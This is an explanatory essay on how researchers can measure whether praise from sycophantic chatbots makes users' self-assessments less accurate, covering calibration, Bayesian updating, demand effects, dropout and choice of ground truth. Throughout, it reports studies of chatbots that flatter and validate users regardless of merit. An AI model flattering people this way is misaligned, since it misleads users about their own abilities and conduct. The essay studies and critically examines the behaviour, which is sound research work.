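# Measuring whether AI feedback makes users' self-assessments less calibrated

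## Self-assessment, calibration and three explanations for a shift

A self-assessment is a person's estimate of their own ability, traits, performance or standing relative to others. Psychologists have long compared such estimates with the facts, and more recently have begun to study how the estimates change when a chatbot built on a large language model comments on its user. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje and colleagues (2025) reported that brief conversations with agreeable chatbots "inflated" people's perception that they are better than average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. "Inflated" suggests that the ratings became less accurate, which a rise alone cannot establish.

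Suppose a user places their own reasoning at the 50th percentile of adults, then works through a few arguments with a chatbot that praises their thinking, and afterwards says 58th. If a good test of reasoning would place them at the 60th percentile, their error has shrunk from ten points to two, but if it would place them at the 40th, their error has grown from ten points to eighteen. The chat brought the user closer to the truth if their true percentile is above 54, the midpoint of their two estimates, and further from it if their true percentile is below 54. The rise is eight points in every case, so measuring it more precisely would not show whether the user's self-assessment became more accurate.

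### Calibration, and what "overconfidence" covers

The test result in this example is the ground truth, the independent measure used to check a self-assessment. Calibration is how closely self-assessments match the truth, across people or across one person's answers. *Calibration Research* (Bol and Hacker, 2012) describes it as the degree of fit between judged and actual performance. If a well-calibrated person reports 70 per cent confidence over a long run of answers, about 70 per cent of those answers are right. Strictly speaking, calibration is a property of a set of estimates, so one user's estimate of their percentile can only be nearer to the truth or further from it.

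Estimates can also be accurate overall but wrong on individual items. Bol and Hacker imagine a student who correctly predicts a score of 85 per cent on a test, but is confident about the items they miss and unsure about those they get right. The student's overall calibration is perfect, but they lack discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones or, across people, how well self-assessments separate strong performers from weak ones. Praise that raised everyone's self-rating by exactly eight points would not change discrimination between people, but could change calibration considerably.

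Researchers use "overconfidence" for at least three different errors, which Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, separated with examples from quizzes:

- Overestimation is believing that one's score or ability is higher than it is. A student thinks they answered five of ten questions correctly and in fact got three.
- Overplacement is believing that one ranks higher relative to others than one does. A student guesses that hers was the best score in the class, when half of the class did better.
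- Overprecision is being more certain of an estimate than its accuracy warrants. A hundred students are each at least 90 per cent sure that they scored below five, and twenty of them scored above it. (These twenty were too sure of having done badly, so overprecision need not flatter anyone.)

The errors do not always occur together. Moore and Healy gave 82 participants 18 trivia quizzes of ten questions each. On average, participants overestimated their own scores by 0.79 of a point on the hard quizzes and underestimated them by 0.22 on the easy ones. When comparing themselves with other people, they did the opposite, placing themselves too low on hard quizzes and too high on easy ones. Asking chatbot users whether they are better than average therefore measures placement, not whether they would overestimate their scores on a test. The better-than-average effect, the finding that most people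 rate themselves above average on desirable traits, also concerns placement, as does the percentile in the opening example.

### Praise from a chatbot and help from one

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or praise the user regardless of merit. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses "social sycophancy" to mean affirmation of the users themselves, including their actions, perspectives and self-image. In one example, a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the chatbot replies "You did what's right for you", which contradicts the user's statement but still validates the user. Cheng and colleagues add that such affirmation is hard to check against an external ground truth. This makes its effect on calibration harder to measure.

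Showing that a chatbot is sycophantic does not, on its own, show that it made any particular user's self-assessment worse. A chatbot that praises everyone regardless of merit also praises good reasoners, and its praise of them is accurate. The user who really belongs at the 60th percentile may have heard only indiscriminate flattery and still have come away with a better estimate.

Only a minority of sycophancy research concerns praise. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) sorted 70 papers by whether the chatbot deferred to the user's positions or to the user as a person. Forty-four papers covered open agreement with a user's factual or logical errors. Twelve covered open praise of the user's abilities, character or work, and one covered implicit praise, where a chatbot lowers its standards or defers in ways that suggest the user is competent. Measuring one kind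 of sycophancy also doesn't show how a model will do on another. Google's Gemini was the most sycophantic model on SycEval, a benchmark that tests whether models give way to factual rebuttals, but the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which tests validation and framing in open-ended advice. A good score on a sycophancy benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot's compliments are deserved.

AI feedback is what a chatbot says or implies about the user. AI assistance is help with the task, and it disturbs self-assessment differently. Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, points out that a novice with a chatbot can produce work that looks like an expert's, so the quality of the work no longer shows how competent the person is. Koch's main evidence is an experiment by Fernandes and colleagues, in which people solved logic problems like those on the American law school admission test.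 With a language model's help, participants scored about three points above a normative baseline, but they overestimated their scores by about four points. They misjudged a score they had earned jointly with the model, an error that could occur even if the model never praised them.

AI help does not always raise self-assessments, either. *Beyond Access* (2026) compared the self-assessments of undergraduates learning statistics with their unaided performance. Overestimation was clearest among students who had no chatbot, 33 per cent of whom were overconfident, compared with 19 per cent of those with unrestricted access to one. The average gaps between self-assessment and performance did not differ significantly between groups, so the study does not prove that chatbots lower students' self-assessments. It is still a reason not to assume that every study of AI and self-assessment shows inflation.

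### Three explanations for a higher rating

Suppose that a chatbot praises a group of users and their average self-rating rises from 50 to 58. One explanation is a real loss of calibration, meaning that the users' beliefs about themselves are now less accurate than before. Another is rational updating, in which the users treated the praise as evidence and gave it the weight justified by their prior beliefs about themselves and the chatbot. A third is that the rise is a measurement artifact, caused by how the researcher selected participants and asked the questions. People may answer a repeated question differently the second time, or use a rating scale more generously when they are in a good mood. If the researcher picked people because their first rating was unusually low, many will give a higher one next time whatever happens in between. This is called regression to the mean, and it happens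 because extreme ratings are often partly due to noise that doesn't recur.

A study of opinions gives some reason to distrust simple before-and-after comparisons. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants discussed their views with chatbots whose personas ranged from objective to strongly sycophantic. Confidence in those views rose by an average of 0.382 on a five-point scale, and the mean change did not differ significantly between personas. Perhaps talking a subject through, or being asked about it twice, makes people surer of their views. A researcher who tested only the sycophantic chatbot would have seen a rise and might well have attributed it to flattery. However, the odds of losing confidence were roughly five times as high with the objective chatbot as with the baseline one.

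The three explanations can all hold for the same shift because they concern different relations. Loss of calibration concerns how well beliefs fit the truth, while rational updating concerns how well a belief fits the person's evidence. A measurement artifact is a gap between the change in the reported number and the change in belief that the researcher infers from it. Three of the eight points might come from asking twice, and the other five from a real change in belief. The user may or may not have good grounds for the new belief, and even a well-grounded belief can be false.

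### How sound reasoning from praise can end in error

Bayes' rule makes that last point exact. To follow it, a person takes how plausible each possibility seemed beforehand (the prior), multiplies it by how probable the evidence would be if that possibility were true (the likelihood), and rescales the results so that they add up to one. In notation:

P(ability | praise) ∝ P(praise | ability) × P(ability)

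The bar reads "given" and the sign ∝ reads "is proportional to".

Suppose the user in the example thinks they are equally likely to be at the 60th percentile or the 40th, so their best single estimate is 50. They also believe that the chatbot praises 90 per cent of people at the 60th percentile and 10 per cent of people at the 40th. After the chatbot praises them, the higher possibility has a weight of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and the lower one 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. Rescaled to sum to 1, these become 0.9 and 0.1, and the new best estimate is 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 40 = 58. Given those starting beliefs, 58 is the correct estimate, and a user who stayed at 50 would be ignoring evidence.

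Now suppose that the chatbot praises everybody. The praise then carries no information, and a user who knew this would stay at 50. A user who believes the chatbot is discerning still moves to 58, whichever group they belong to. If half of these users belong at the 60th percentile and half at the 40th, their bias, the average of self-assessment minus ground truth, rises from zero to plus eight. They all followed Bayes' rule, but they were wrong about the feedback process, meaning how often the source praises strong and weak work.

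*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) proves a similar result in a more general setting. If a Bayesian treats examples chosen to fit their own guess as a fair sample, they become more confident in the guess without getting closer to the truth. The paper's experiment asked 557 people to discover a rule about triples of numbers, so it is evidence about the mechanism but not about self-ratings. Knowing about the problem may not fully protect people from it. In simulations from *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026), ideal reasoners who allowed for sycophancy still sometimes became certain of something false, though less often than those who did not.

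This account depends on real users having a mistaken view of the chatbot, and there is weak evidence that they do. Rathje and colleagues found that people saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased, but the conversations were about politics, and trusting a chatbot on politics is different from believing that it praises only people who deserve it. The mistaken view may also be unreasonable. Someone who has watched a chatbot admire the mediocre poems of ten friends, and still takes its praise as a sign of talent, is at fault even if they apply Bayes' rule correctly to an eleventh poem.

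### Whether flattery harms self-knowledge

Cheng and colleagues call sycophancy a societal risk to people's self-perceptions. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) warns that repeated and excessive praise can lead to overconfidence and unrealistic self-assessments, even if encouragement strengthens people's belief in their abilities in the short term. Apparently few users share this worry. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), about 0.26 per cent of users voiced concern about inflated self-importance or a distorted view of themselves.

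Praise that raises self-ratings harms users who already overestimate themselves but may help those who underestimate themselves. Bol and Hacker write that students who overestimate their mastery stop studying too soon and risk failing, while those who underestimate it may go on studying material they already know.

The remedy also depends on the explanation. If users reason sensibly from a wrong idea of how the chatbot gives praise, telling them how freely it does so should bring their ratings at least part of the way back down. If they would think better of themselves even knowing that the praise is worthless, telling them will do little, and the developer has to change the chatbot. If the rise comes from asking the same question twice, only the questionnaire needs to change.

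Lawmakers face the same problem. A California bill, SB 1119, defines excessive sycophancy as behaviour likely to "subvert or impair the user's autonomy, decision making, or choice". Ye and colleagues objected that nobody can comply with this definition without knowing which behaviours cause the impairment, which the bill does not specify. A regulator who treated every rise in self-ratings as an impairment would also include the user at the 60th percentile, whose higher self-rating is more accurate.

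## What the chatbot experiments measured, and whether beliefs or only answers changed

Most experiments on flattery by chatbots randomly assign people to talk to different chatbots, then compare the groups. Random assignment should make the groups much alike beforehand, so a clear difference in how they rate themselves afterwards is good evidence that the chatbots caused it. But that difference doesn't show whether people came to think differently of themselves or only answered the questionnaire differently.

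### Arguing about gun control, then rating one's intelligence

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, a preprint from September 2025, reports three experiments in which 3,285 people talked with chatbots, mostly about politics and not about themselves. Hedrih (2026) describes the experiments in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with a chatbot instructed to validate their perspective. Another group's chatbot was instructed to question their beliefs, and a third group's had no special instructions. A control group chatted about owning dogs and cats.

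The second experiment changed the topics to abortion, immigration and universal healthcare, and used the newer GPT-5 with 1,019 people. The third experiment used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini with 1,183 people. It left out the chatbot without instructions and split the agreeable and disagreeable chatbots into versions that supplied facts and versions that only validated or disagreed with the user.

The effects on political attitudes were modest. *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the sycophantic chatbot made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised certainty by 4.04 points, while the disagreeable one lowered extremity by 2.28 points relative to the control group. GPT-4o without instructions did not significantly increase extremity, though the researchers had predicted it would. An effect found with a deliberately agreeable chatbot may therefore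 be weak or absent in the product people ordinarily use.

The rise in better-than-average ratings is also a difference between randomly assigned groups, so it supports the claim that sycophantic chats raised those ratings, but not a claim about their accuracy. The percentage-point results for attitudes don't show how large the rise was, since someone can become much surer about gun control without thinking any better of their own empathy.

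It is surprising that a chatbot's agreement about immigration should affect how empathetic people think they are. Perhaps they reasoned that a knowledgeable system would only agree with a sensible person. The chatbot's facts may also have made them feel well informed, or they may have enjoyed the conversation and rated themselves more generously. The third experiment has the right conditions to distinguish these explanations. Rathje and colleagues found that one-sided facts drove the change in attitudes, while validation drove enjoyment. Enjoyment would therefore be a poor explanation if self-ratings rose only when the chatbot supplied facts, and a better one if validation alone raised them.

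### Being in the right

Cheng and colleagues asked the narrower question of how far people thought they had behaved rightly in a particular dispute. Two of their three experiments, with 804 and 801 participants, used posts from a Reddit forum where strangers decide who is at fault. In each case, the forum had ruled against the poster, but GPT-4o had sided with them. Participants imagined being the poster, read a reply that approved or disapproved of what they had done, and rated their behaviour on a scale from 1 to 7. Approval produced ratings about 2.0 points higher than disapproval in one experiment and 1.5 points higher in the other.

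In the remaining experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot over eight rounds. Those whose chatbot took their side rated themselves about one point higher on being in the right than those whose chatbot did not.

In the imagined disputes, the forum's verdict serves as a rough standard, and the chatbot's approval moved people's judgments away from it. However, they were judging someone else's behaviour. In the live conversations, participants discussed their own conduct, but there was no outside verdict on it, so some of those who became more confident that they were in the right may have been correct.

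In the live experiment, Cheng and colleagues instructed one chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". They had no neutral group because they found that readers often took neutral replies as approval. The one-point difference is therefore between approval and disapproval, and doesn't show how much either changed ratings on its own. The published figures imply averages of about 5.2 after approval and 4.2 after disapproval. If people would have answered 5.2 without a chatbot, approval had no effect and disapproval lowered their ratings by a point. Participants gave their rating only after the conversation, so there is no earlier rating to check this against.

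There is some evidence that participants' views changed, and not only their ratings. Cheng and colleagues also examined letters that participants wrote to the other person in the dispute. Among those who had met disapproval from the chatbot, 75 per cent apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had met approval. The analysis was exploratory, and the letters went to the researchers, not to the other person. Still, writing an apology takes more thought than moving one place along a scale, and it would be strange for so many letters to differ if participants' views of the dispute had not changed.

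### Experiments that found little or no effect

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) followed 992 people who discussed relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The chatbot drew on summaries of earlier conversations for one group and on a survey about the participant for another. It had no information about participants in a third group. The outcomes included general self-efficacy, a person's sense that they can cope with problems and reach their goals.

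Neither kind of personalisation changed self-efficacy. After adjustment for earlier self-efficacy, the group with remembered conversations scored 0.05 points lower than the group without personalisation, and the survey group scored 0.001 points lower. The standard errors were about 0.04, so the 95 per cent intervals exclude a benefit of more than roughly 0.08 points from either kind. This is a fairly precise null result for personalisation, but it doesn't show whether praise had an effect, because everybody in the study talked to a chatbot and any lift that all three chatbots gave would cancel out of the comparison. Akbulut and colleagues had also changed the instructions for all three chatbots after a pilot in which the model sometimes escalated the emotional content of conversations. If that change made the chatbots less effusive, the study was an even weaker test of flattery.

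Comparisons between a sycophantic chatbot and an ordinary one have a similar problem. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, a model without special instructions agreed with users' stated views 71.7 per cent of the time on one benchmark, compared with 54.8 per cent for the version that put accuracy first and 89.5 per cent for the most sycophantic version. A researcher who finds no difference between the two chatbots may have compared one that often agrees with users to one that agrees even more often.

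The same paper includes a study of feedback on people's own work. The 198 participants wrote two emails and revised them after receiving comments from a chatbot. A language model scored the drafts from 0 to 5 using the rubric of an English-language test. The quality of the final emails did not differ significantly between chatbots. A similar study could measure calibration by also asking the writers to predict their scores before and after the feedback.

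In one experiment, however, advice from a flattering language model moved people, on average, away from their initial leanings. According to the abstract, published on the website Human Progress, 1,500 people took the model's advice on decisions drawn from economics and the social sciences. The model favoured considerations that supported what people were already inclined to do, and the vast majority of predictions in a survey of experts were contrary to the result. One possible explanation is that even a slanted list of considerations may include something the user had overlooked. The experiment measured choices, not self-ratings, but it is a reason not to infer the direction of a chatbot's effect from its tone.

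### Guessing what the researcher wants

Participants who spend ten minutes with a flattering chatbot and are then asked whether they are smarter than average can probably guess what the study is about. They may give a high rating to please the researcher, or a low one to show that flattery doesn't work on them. Psychologists call such responses demand effects. Random assignment does not remove them, because only one group is flattered and the flattery itself hints at the study's purpose.

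Researchers usually check for this by asking participants what they think the study was testing before debriefing them. If self-assessments rise only among those who guessed correctly, the result is suspect. But the check is imperfect, since people who guess a study's purpose may also react differently to praise.

De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, proposed a more direct test, in which the researcher creates demand on purpose and measures how far it moves the answers. Applied to self-ratings, the method would tell a random half of each group that the researchers expect people to rate themselves higher than they normally would, and tell the other half that they expect lower ratings. Write S⁺ and S⁻ for the average ratings after the sycophantic chatbot with the upward and downward hints, and N⁺ and N⁻ for the averages after a neutral one. If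 the hints push at least as hard as whatever participants would have guessed for themselves, the effect of the chatbot without any demand lies between

S⁻ − N⁺ and S⁺ − N⁻.

Suppose the averages are 56 and 60 after the sycophantic chatbot, depending on the hint, and 49 and 51 after the neutral one. The effect is then between 5 and 11 points, so a wish to please cannot explain all of it. If the hints had moved the averages more, from 54 to 62 after the sycophantic chatbot and from 46 to 54 after the neutral one, the effect would be between 0 and 16 points, and a wish to please could explain all of it.

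Across eleven standard experimental tasks, de Quidt and colleagues estimated bounds on demand effects that averaged 0.13 standard deviations, which they took as a sign that typical demand effects are modest. Demand effects of that size are unlikely to explain large changes in self-ratings but could explain small ones. If self-ratings on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 20, 0.13 standard deviations is 2.6 points, about the size of the change in political extremity that Rathje and colleagues found. Demand effects may also differ in size when people rate their own intelligence rather than play the games that economists usually study.

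### Paying for accurate answers

Another remedy is to reward accurate answers. The researcher tells participants that they will take a reasoning test and asks for the probability that they will score in the top half. More accurate estimates give participants a better chance of winning a prize. This method requires a score to check the estimates against, so it suits reasoning better than empathy, and it would not have worked for the live disputes in Cheng and colleagues' experiment.

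A common version is the binarised scoring rule. A participant reports a probability p. If they do land in the top half, they win the prize with probability 1 − (1 − p)², and if they don't, with probability 1 − p². For someone who really believes that their chance is q, the overall chance of winning works out as

1 − q(1 − q) − (p − q)².

Only the last term depends on what they report, and it lowers their chance of winning least when p equals q, so in theory they do best by reporting honestly. But the incentive is weak. Somebody who believes 60 per cent and reports 70 lowers their chance of winning by (0.1)², or one percentage point. If the prize is ten pounds, giving the answer they think the researcher wants costs them ten pence on average.

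People also do not always respond to the rule as the theory predicts. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (2022), Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson found that participants reported less truthfully when they had more information about these incentives, and that the false reports tended towards the centre of the scale. In a study of overconfidence, such reports would understate the effect of praise and make overconfident people look better calibrated than they were. If praise raised a group's actual belief from 60 to 80 per cent, and everyone reported a figure halfway between their belief and 50, the reports would rise only from 55 to 65, half the change in belief.

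It probably helps to tell participants plainly that an honest answer gives them the best chance of the prize, and to explain the formula only to those who ask. Giving the test before the conversation, and withholding the result until the end, prevents participants from predicting a low score and then getting questions wrong to make the prediction come true.

### Good moods and second measurements

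Praise may also raise self-ratings by putting people in a good mood. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 391 people discuss a personal situation with either a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot and rate the support they received. The researchers report that sycophantic chatbots immediately provide emotional support and esteem support, the kind that makes a person feel capable or valued. Feeling supported is not the same as holding a higher opinion of oneself, but it could easily raise a self-rating made a minute later.

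Some of the evidence counts against mood as a general explanation. In one of their experiments with imagined disputes, Cheng and colleagues wrote each reply in two styles, warm and personal or neutral and machine-like. The content of the reply had a large effect on how right people thought they were, but the style had no significant effect. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, participants found the accuracy-first chatbot less satisfying and less respectful than the others, but they changed their opinions about as often whichever chatbot they had. Both findings concern fairly definite judgments, about a dispute or a policy. Mood can probably affect answers more when the question is vaguer, such as "How empathetic are you compared with other people?"

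A mood effect also shows up in ratings that the conversation gave people no reason to revise. If a friendly conversation about immigration raises people's opinion of their singing as much as their opinion of their intelligence, they probably haven't learned anything about either. The same applies if they also rate a stranger's singing more highly.

Researchers often measure mood after the conversation and adjust for it statistically. This can mislead, because a person may be cheerful because they have concluded that they are clever, and the adjustment would then remove part of the real change in belief. It is better to give the comparison group an equally enjoyable conversation without praise. The chat about dogs and cats in Rathje and colleagues' experiments partly does this, if people enjoyed it as much as they enjoyed agreement about gun control.

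Researchers can also ask the same questions again after a day or a week, when a good mood from a short chat should have worn off. A rise in self-ratings that lasts that long is hard to attribute to mood. If the rise has disappeared, the result is more ambiguous, because people forget compliments, and a week of ordinary life may have corrected a belief they sincerely held. Some participants can skip the immediate questionnaire and answer only the later one, since people who answer both may remember their first number and repeat it to be consistent.

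A rating that reflects a passing mood may still express a sincere belief. Someone who feels brilliant for an hour believes it during that hour, and might send off a job application because of it. To learn both whether a change lasts and whether the answers are sincere, a study needs to collect ratings again after a delay, which separates lasting changes from brief ones, and pay participants for accuracy, which separates sincere answers from polite ones.

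### When the scale changes its meaning

A person's answer can also change because they now understand the question's wording differently. George Howard, a psychologist who wrote about the problem in 1980, called it response-shift bias. Suppose a woman rates her empathy at 5 out of 7, thinking of how often she comforts people. A chatbot then tells her that seeing both sides of an argument is a form of empathy. She is good at that, so she now answers 6. Her rating rose because she applied a broader idea of empathy, although she learned nothing new about her own behaviour.

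When participants compare themselves with the average person, they can rate themselves higher simply because their opinion of the average person has fallen. After ten minutes of one-sided facts about gun control, for example, a participant may picture the average person as someone on the other side who has never heard those facts. A single better-than-average question can't distinguish this from a higher opinion of oneself, which is a reason to have participants rate themselves and the average person separately.

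Howard's remedy was to ask people, after an intervention, to rate again how they had been before it. If the woman now says that she was already a 6 this morning, the apparent improvement came from a change in how she uses the scale. This method suits a training course, which aims to change the skill itself, but it works badly for praise. Nobody supposes that a chat made them more intelligent, so someone who has sincerely raised their opinion of their intelligence will say they were just as intelligent this morning. Someone whose scale has shifted will give the same answer, so researchers can't use the retrospective question to distinguish the two.

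A better method is to have participants rate fixed descriptions of imaginary people before and after the conversation, such as a man who notices when a colleague is upset but rarely says anything. If the ratings change, participants may be using the scale differently. Mood can also affect the ratings, so a change suggests a problem without identifying its cause. Questions with less room for interpretation avoid much of this difficulty. "How many of these 20 reasoning problems would you get right?" means much the same before and after a conversation, and researchers can check the answer.

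### Who is left at the end

A group's average self-rating will rise when low raters drop out, even if nobody's answer changes. Take 100 participants, half of whom rate themselves at 40 and half at 60, for an average of 50. If 20 of the low raters quit because they find the chatbot's praise unconvincing, the remaining 80 average 52.5, and an analyst who looks only at them will see a rise of 2.5 points. A critical chatbot could drive away different people, and the praised and criticized groups would then no longer be comparable.

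Unequal dropout between groups is an obvious sign that dropout may have biased the results. In the five-day study by Akbulut and colleagues, 999 of the 1,107 people who completed the first session completed all five, a loss of 9.75 per cent, and the rates did not differ significantly between the chatbots. This is reassuring, but dropout could still bias the results, because equal numbers can leave for opposite reasons. Comparing the first ratings of those who left and those who stayed, separately for each chatbot, is more informative, but it requires a rating from before the conversation.

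The best remedy is to keep collecting answers from people who abandon the chatbot, and to analyse everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to. If answers are still missing, a researcher can calculate how much they could bias the result. One example is the live experiment by Cheng and colleagues, who recruited 1,713 people and screened out 881 who could not recall a suitable conflict. This screening happened before any conversation, so it limits whom the result applies to but does not bias the comparison. They then excluded 32 of the remaining 832 for failing an attention check.

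The 32 exclusions cannot explain the result, even in the worst case. That case assumes that 416 people were assigned to each chatbot, that all 32 exclusions came from the approving one, and that all 32 people would have given the lowest possible rating. The average after approval would then fall from 5.2 to about 4.9, and the difference between the groups would shrink from one point to about 0.7.

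Smaller effects are less likely to hold up under this check. Missing answers can move a group's average by up to the share of people missing times the length of the scale. With 9.75 per cent missing on a 100-point scale, each group's average could move by nearly ten points, which is more than an eight-point rise in self-ratings. A follow-up a week later is the best protection against the effects of mood, but it will usually lose more people than that. The researcher then has to rely on what those people said at the start, or pay them enough to come back.

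## Choosing a ground truth

Suppose a study has accounted for mood, politeness and dropout, and its participants sincerely rate themselves higher than before. To tell whether their self-assessments have become more accurate, the researcher needs an independent measure of the qualities they are rating. A badly chosen measure can make an accurate self-assessment look wrong.

### Matching the measure to the question

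The ground truth has to measure what people rated. Good intelligence tests are slow and expensive, so researchers sometimes use a shorter test instead. *Gender Differences in Self-Estimated Intelligence* cites one study in which self-estimated intelligence correlated at 0.25 with a vocabulary test, and another in which it correlated at 0.29 with Raven's matrices, a test of reasoning about patterns. (A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that neither helps predict the other.) Someone who thinks of intelligence as skill with numbers could rate that skill accurately and still do badly on the vocabulary test.

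Small differences in the question can change people's self-assessments. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, surveyed 349 technical workers about how much AI tools helped them. The median worker reported working three times as fast, but the median answers to three questions about the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Both answers can be right, because AI makes it easy to do things that were hardly worth doing before, such as building an interactive dashboard for a researcher's data. Checking the claims about speed against the value of the work could therefore make accurate claims look exaggerated.

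The comparison group in the question must also match the group used to score the answer. Suppose a study recruits at a university and a volunteer claims to reason better than 70 per cent of adults. The claim may be right, but if the volunteer beats only half of the other volunteers, scoring it against them makes it look 20 points too high. Naming the group also seems to make self-estimates track test scores more closely. *How Smart Do You Think You Are?* (Freund and Kasten, 2011) pooled 154 correlations between self-estimated and tested cognitive ability from 41 studies. Correlations were about 0.14 higher when people compared themselves with a named group than when they used an absolute scale, although the 95 per cent interval ran from almost zero to 0.26.

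The measure should describe the person at the time of the rating, or at whatever later time the question specifies. If a student rates their statistics skills in September and takes the exam in May, the rating may have been accurate in September even if it doesn't match the exam score.

The right ground truth also depends on whether the question is about what the person can do alone or with a chatbot's help. In the experiment by Fernandes and colleagues, participants overestimated their scores on law-school logic problems. They had solved the problems with a language model's help and were estimating the resulting score, so it was right to check their estimates against that joint score. The joint score would be the wrong check on answers to "How good are you at logic?" Someone who says "I can write a decent cover letter" may well mean with help, so the researcher has to ask which they mean.

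### Error, independence and a moving target

A reliable test gives a person roughly the same score each time. The usual measure of a test's error is

standard error = standard deviation × √(1 − reliability).

IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15, so a test with a reliability of 0.90 has a standard error of 4.74 points. If the reliability were 0.50, the standard error would be 10.6 points, and a person who knew their own ability exactly would often seem to be wrong by ten points. Researchers can partly correct for this, but only if they know the test's reliability.

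The measure also has to be independent of the self-rating. If a manager reads an employee's self-appraisal before rating the employee, the two ratings will probably agree, but that is weak evidence that the self-appraisal is accurate.

Keeping the ground truth independent of the chatbot is harder. Judges who score an essay that the chatbot has polished are partly scoring the chatbot's work. If the model that praised an essay also marks it, a writer who believed the praise will look well calibrated, because the same preferences produced both the praise and the mark. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, a chatbot commented on drafts of emails, and another language model then scored the emails. Using human markers, or at least checking the model's scores against theirs, would be safer for measuring calibration with that design.

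Finally, the conversation may change the user's ability. Suppose a user tests at the 50th percentile before the chat and afterwards estimates that they are at the 58th. If the chatbot explained two common fallacies and they now reason at the 58th percentile, their estimate is correct, but comparing it with the old score would give an error of eight points. If the chatbot's praise made them careless and they now reason at the 45th percentile, their estimate is off by 13 points, but the same comparison would still give eight.

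Testing people only before the conversation guards against deliberate failure, but it cannot detect whether the conversation changed their ability. Researchers could test everyone beforehand and give a random subset a second, equivalent test afterwards. People in the subset would make no paid predictions about the second test, so they would have no reason to fail it. If their scores differ between the sycophantic and neutral chatbots, the conversation changed what people could do, and researchers can adjust the ground truth for each group.

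### Intelligence and other things with scores

Of the traits on which chatbot users have rated themselves, intelligence has the best ground truth. Test scores also show how little self-ratings reveal about performance. Freund and Kasten's average correlation was 0.33. A researcher who knew nothing about a person and guessed an IQ of 100 would typically be wrong by 15 points. Using the person's own estimate as a predictor reduces that to

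15 × √(1 − 0.33²) = 14.16 points,

an improvement of less than one point. Researchers therefore can't use a self-rating from before the chat as a substitute for the truth and count every later departure from it as an error.

The result for intelligence is typical. *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?* (Zell and Krizan, 2014) combined 22 meta-analyses covering schoolwork, sport, medicine, memory and jobs. The average correlation between self-evaluation and performance was 0.29, ranging from 0.09 for nonverbal skills, such as telling from someone's face whether they are lying, to 0.63 for competence in a language. Language learners constantly find out whether others understand them, while people who try to spot lies rarely find out whether they were right.

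Measurement error explains part of the weakness. Among ten meta-analyses that reported both figures, correcting for it raised the average correlation from 0.27 to 0.35. Specific self-evaluations were more accurate than global ones, with averages of 0.28 and 0.18, so "How many of these problems will you solve?" should be a better question than "How intelligent are you?" The average was only slightly higher when people evaluated themselves after the test (0.29) than before it (0.27). This is mildly good news for a chatbot study, since giving the test first probably won't make participants' self-assessments much more accurate.

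These correlations measure discrimination. As Zell and Krizan point out, a correlation shows neither the direction nor the size of a bias. To learn whether praise led people to overrate themselves, the researcher needs self-assessments and scores in the same units.

No standard test exists for much of the work people show to chatbots, but experts can judge an essay or a business plan without knowing who wrote it, what the writer thought of it or which chatbot commented on it. With two or more experts, the researcher can see how far they agree. If they hardly agree, the writer's disagreement with their average means little. Zell and Krizan found that self-assessments correlated less with subjectively scored performance (0.22) than with objective tests (0.30), perhaps because human judges add errors. Even so, a blind panel is a better check on a writer's opinion of an essay than an intelligence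 test would be.

Later outcomes, such as exam results, sales or a job offer, are appealing because people care about them, but they depend on much besides ability. *The self–other knowledge asymmetry in cognitive intelligence, emotional intelligence, and creativity* (Neubauer, Pribil and colleagues, 2018) cites meta-analyses in which intelligence tests correlated at about 0.5 with success at work, which leaves most of the variation in success to other causes. Praise can also affect the outcome. A novelist whom a chatbot has called brilliant may send the manuscript to forty publishers instead of two and get it published through persistence, and publication would then seem to confirm the chatbot's praise.

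### Empathy, and what other people can see

For traits like empathy, researchers can ask people who know the participant instead of using a test. Vazire (2010), in *Who Knows What About a Person?*, proposed that people judge themselves more accurately than others do on traits that are hard to observe, such as proneness to anxiety, while others are more accurate on traits that carry a strong value judgment, such as intellect. In her study, 165 participants rated themselves, and four friends and up to four strangers rated each of them. The participants also completed tasks that supplied an objective measure, according to WashU's news release *Others may know us better than we know ourselves, study finds* (2010).

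Vazire later described the findings in *Who knows you best?*, an article for the Association for Psychological Science. On traits like intelligence and beauty, some people overestimated themselves and others underestimated themselves, and their self-views had almost no relationship to reality. People close to them gave high ratings, often higher than the self-ratings, but rated the smartest people above the less smart. Friends' reports can therefore help a researcher tell strong performers from weak ones, but they would be misleading as a measure of bias. If friends place someone at the 75th percentile and the person says 65th, that person looks modest, even if a test would put them at the 50th. Vazire called parents' ratings "useless" and said her team had mostly stopped collecting them.

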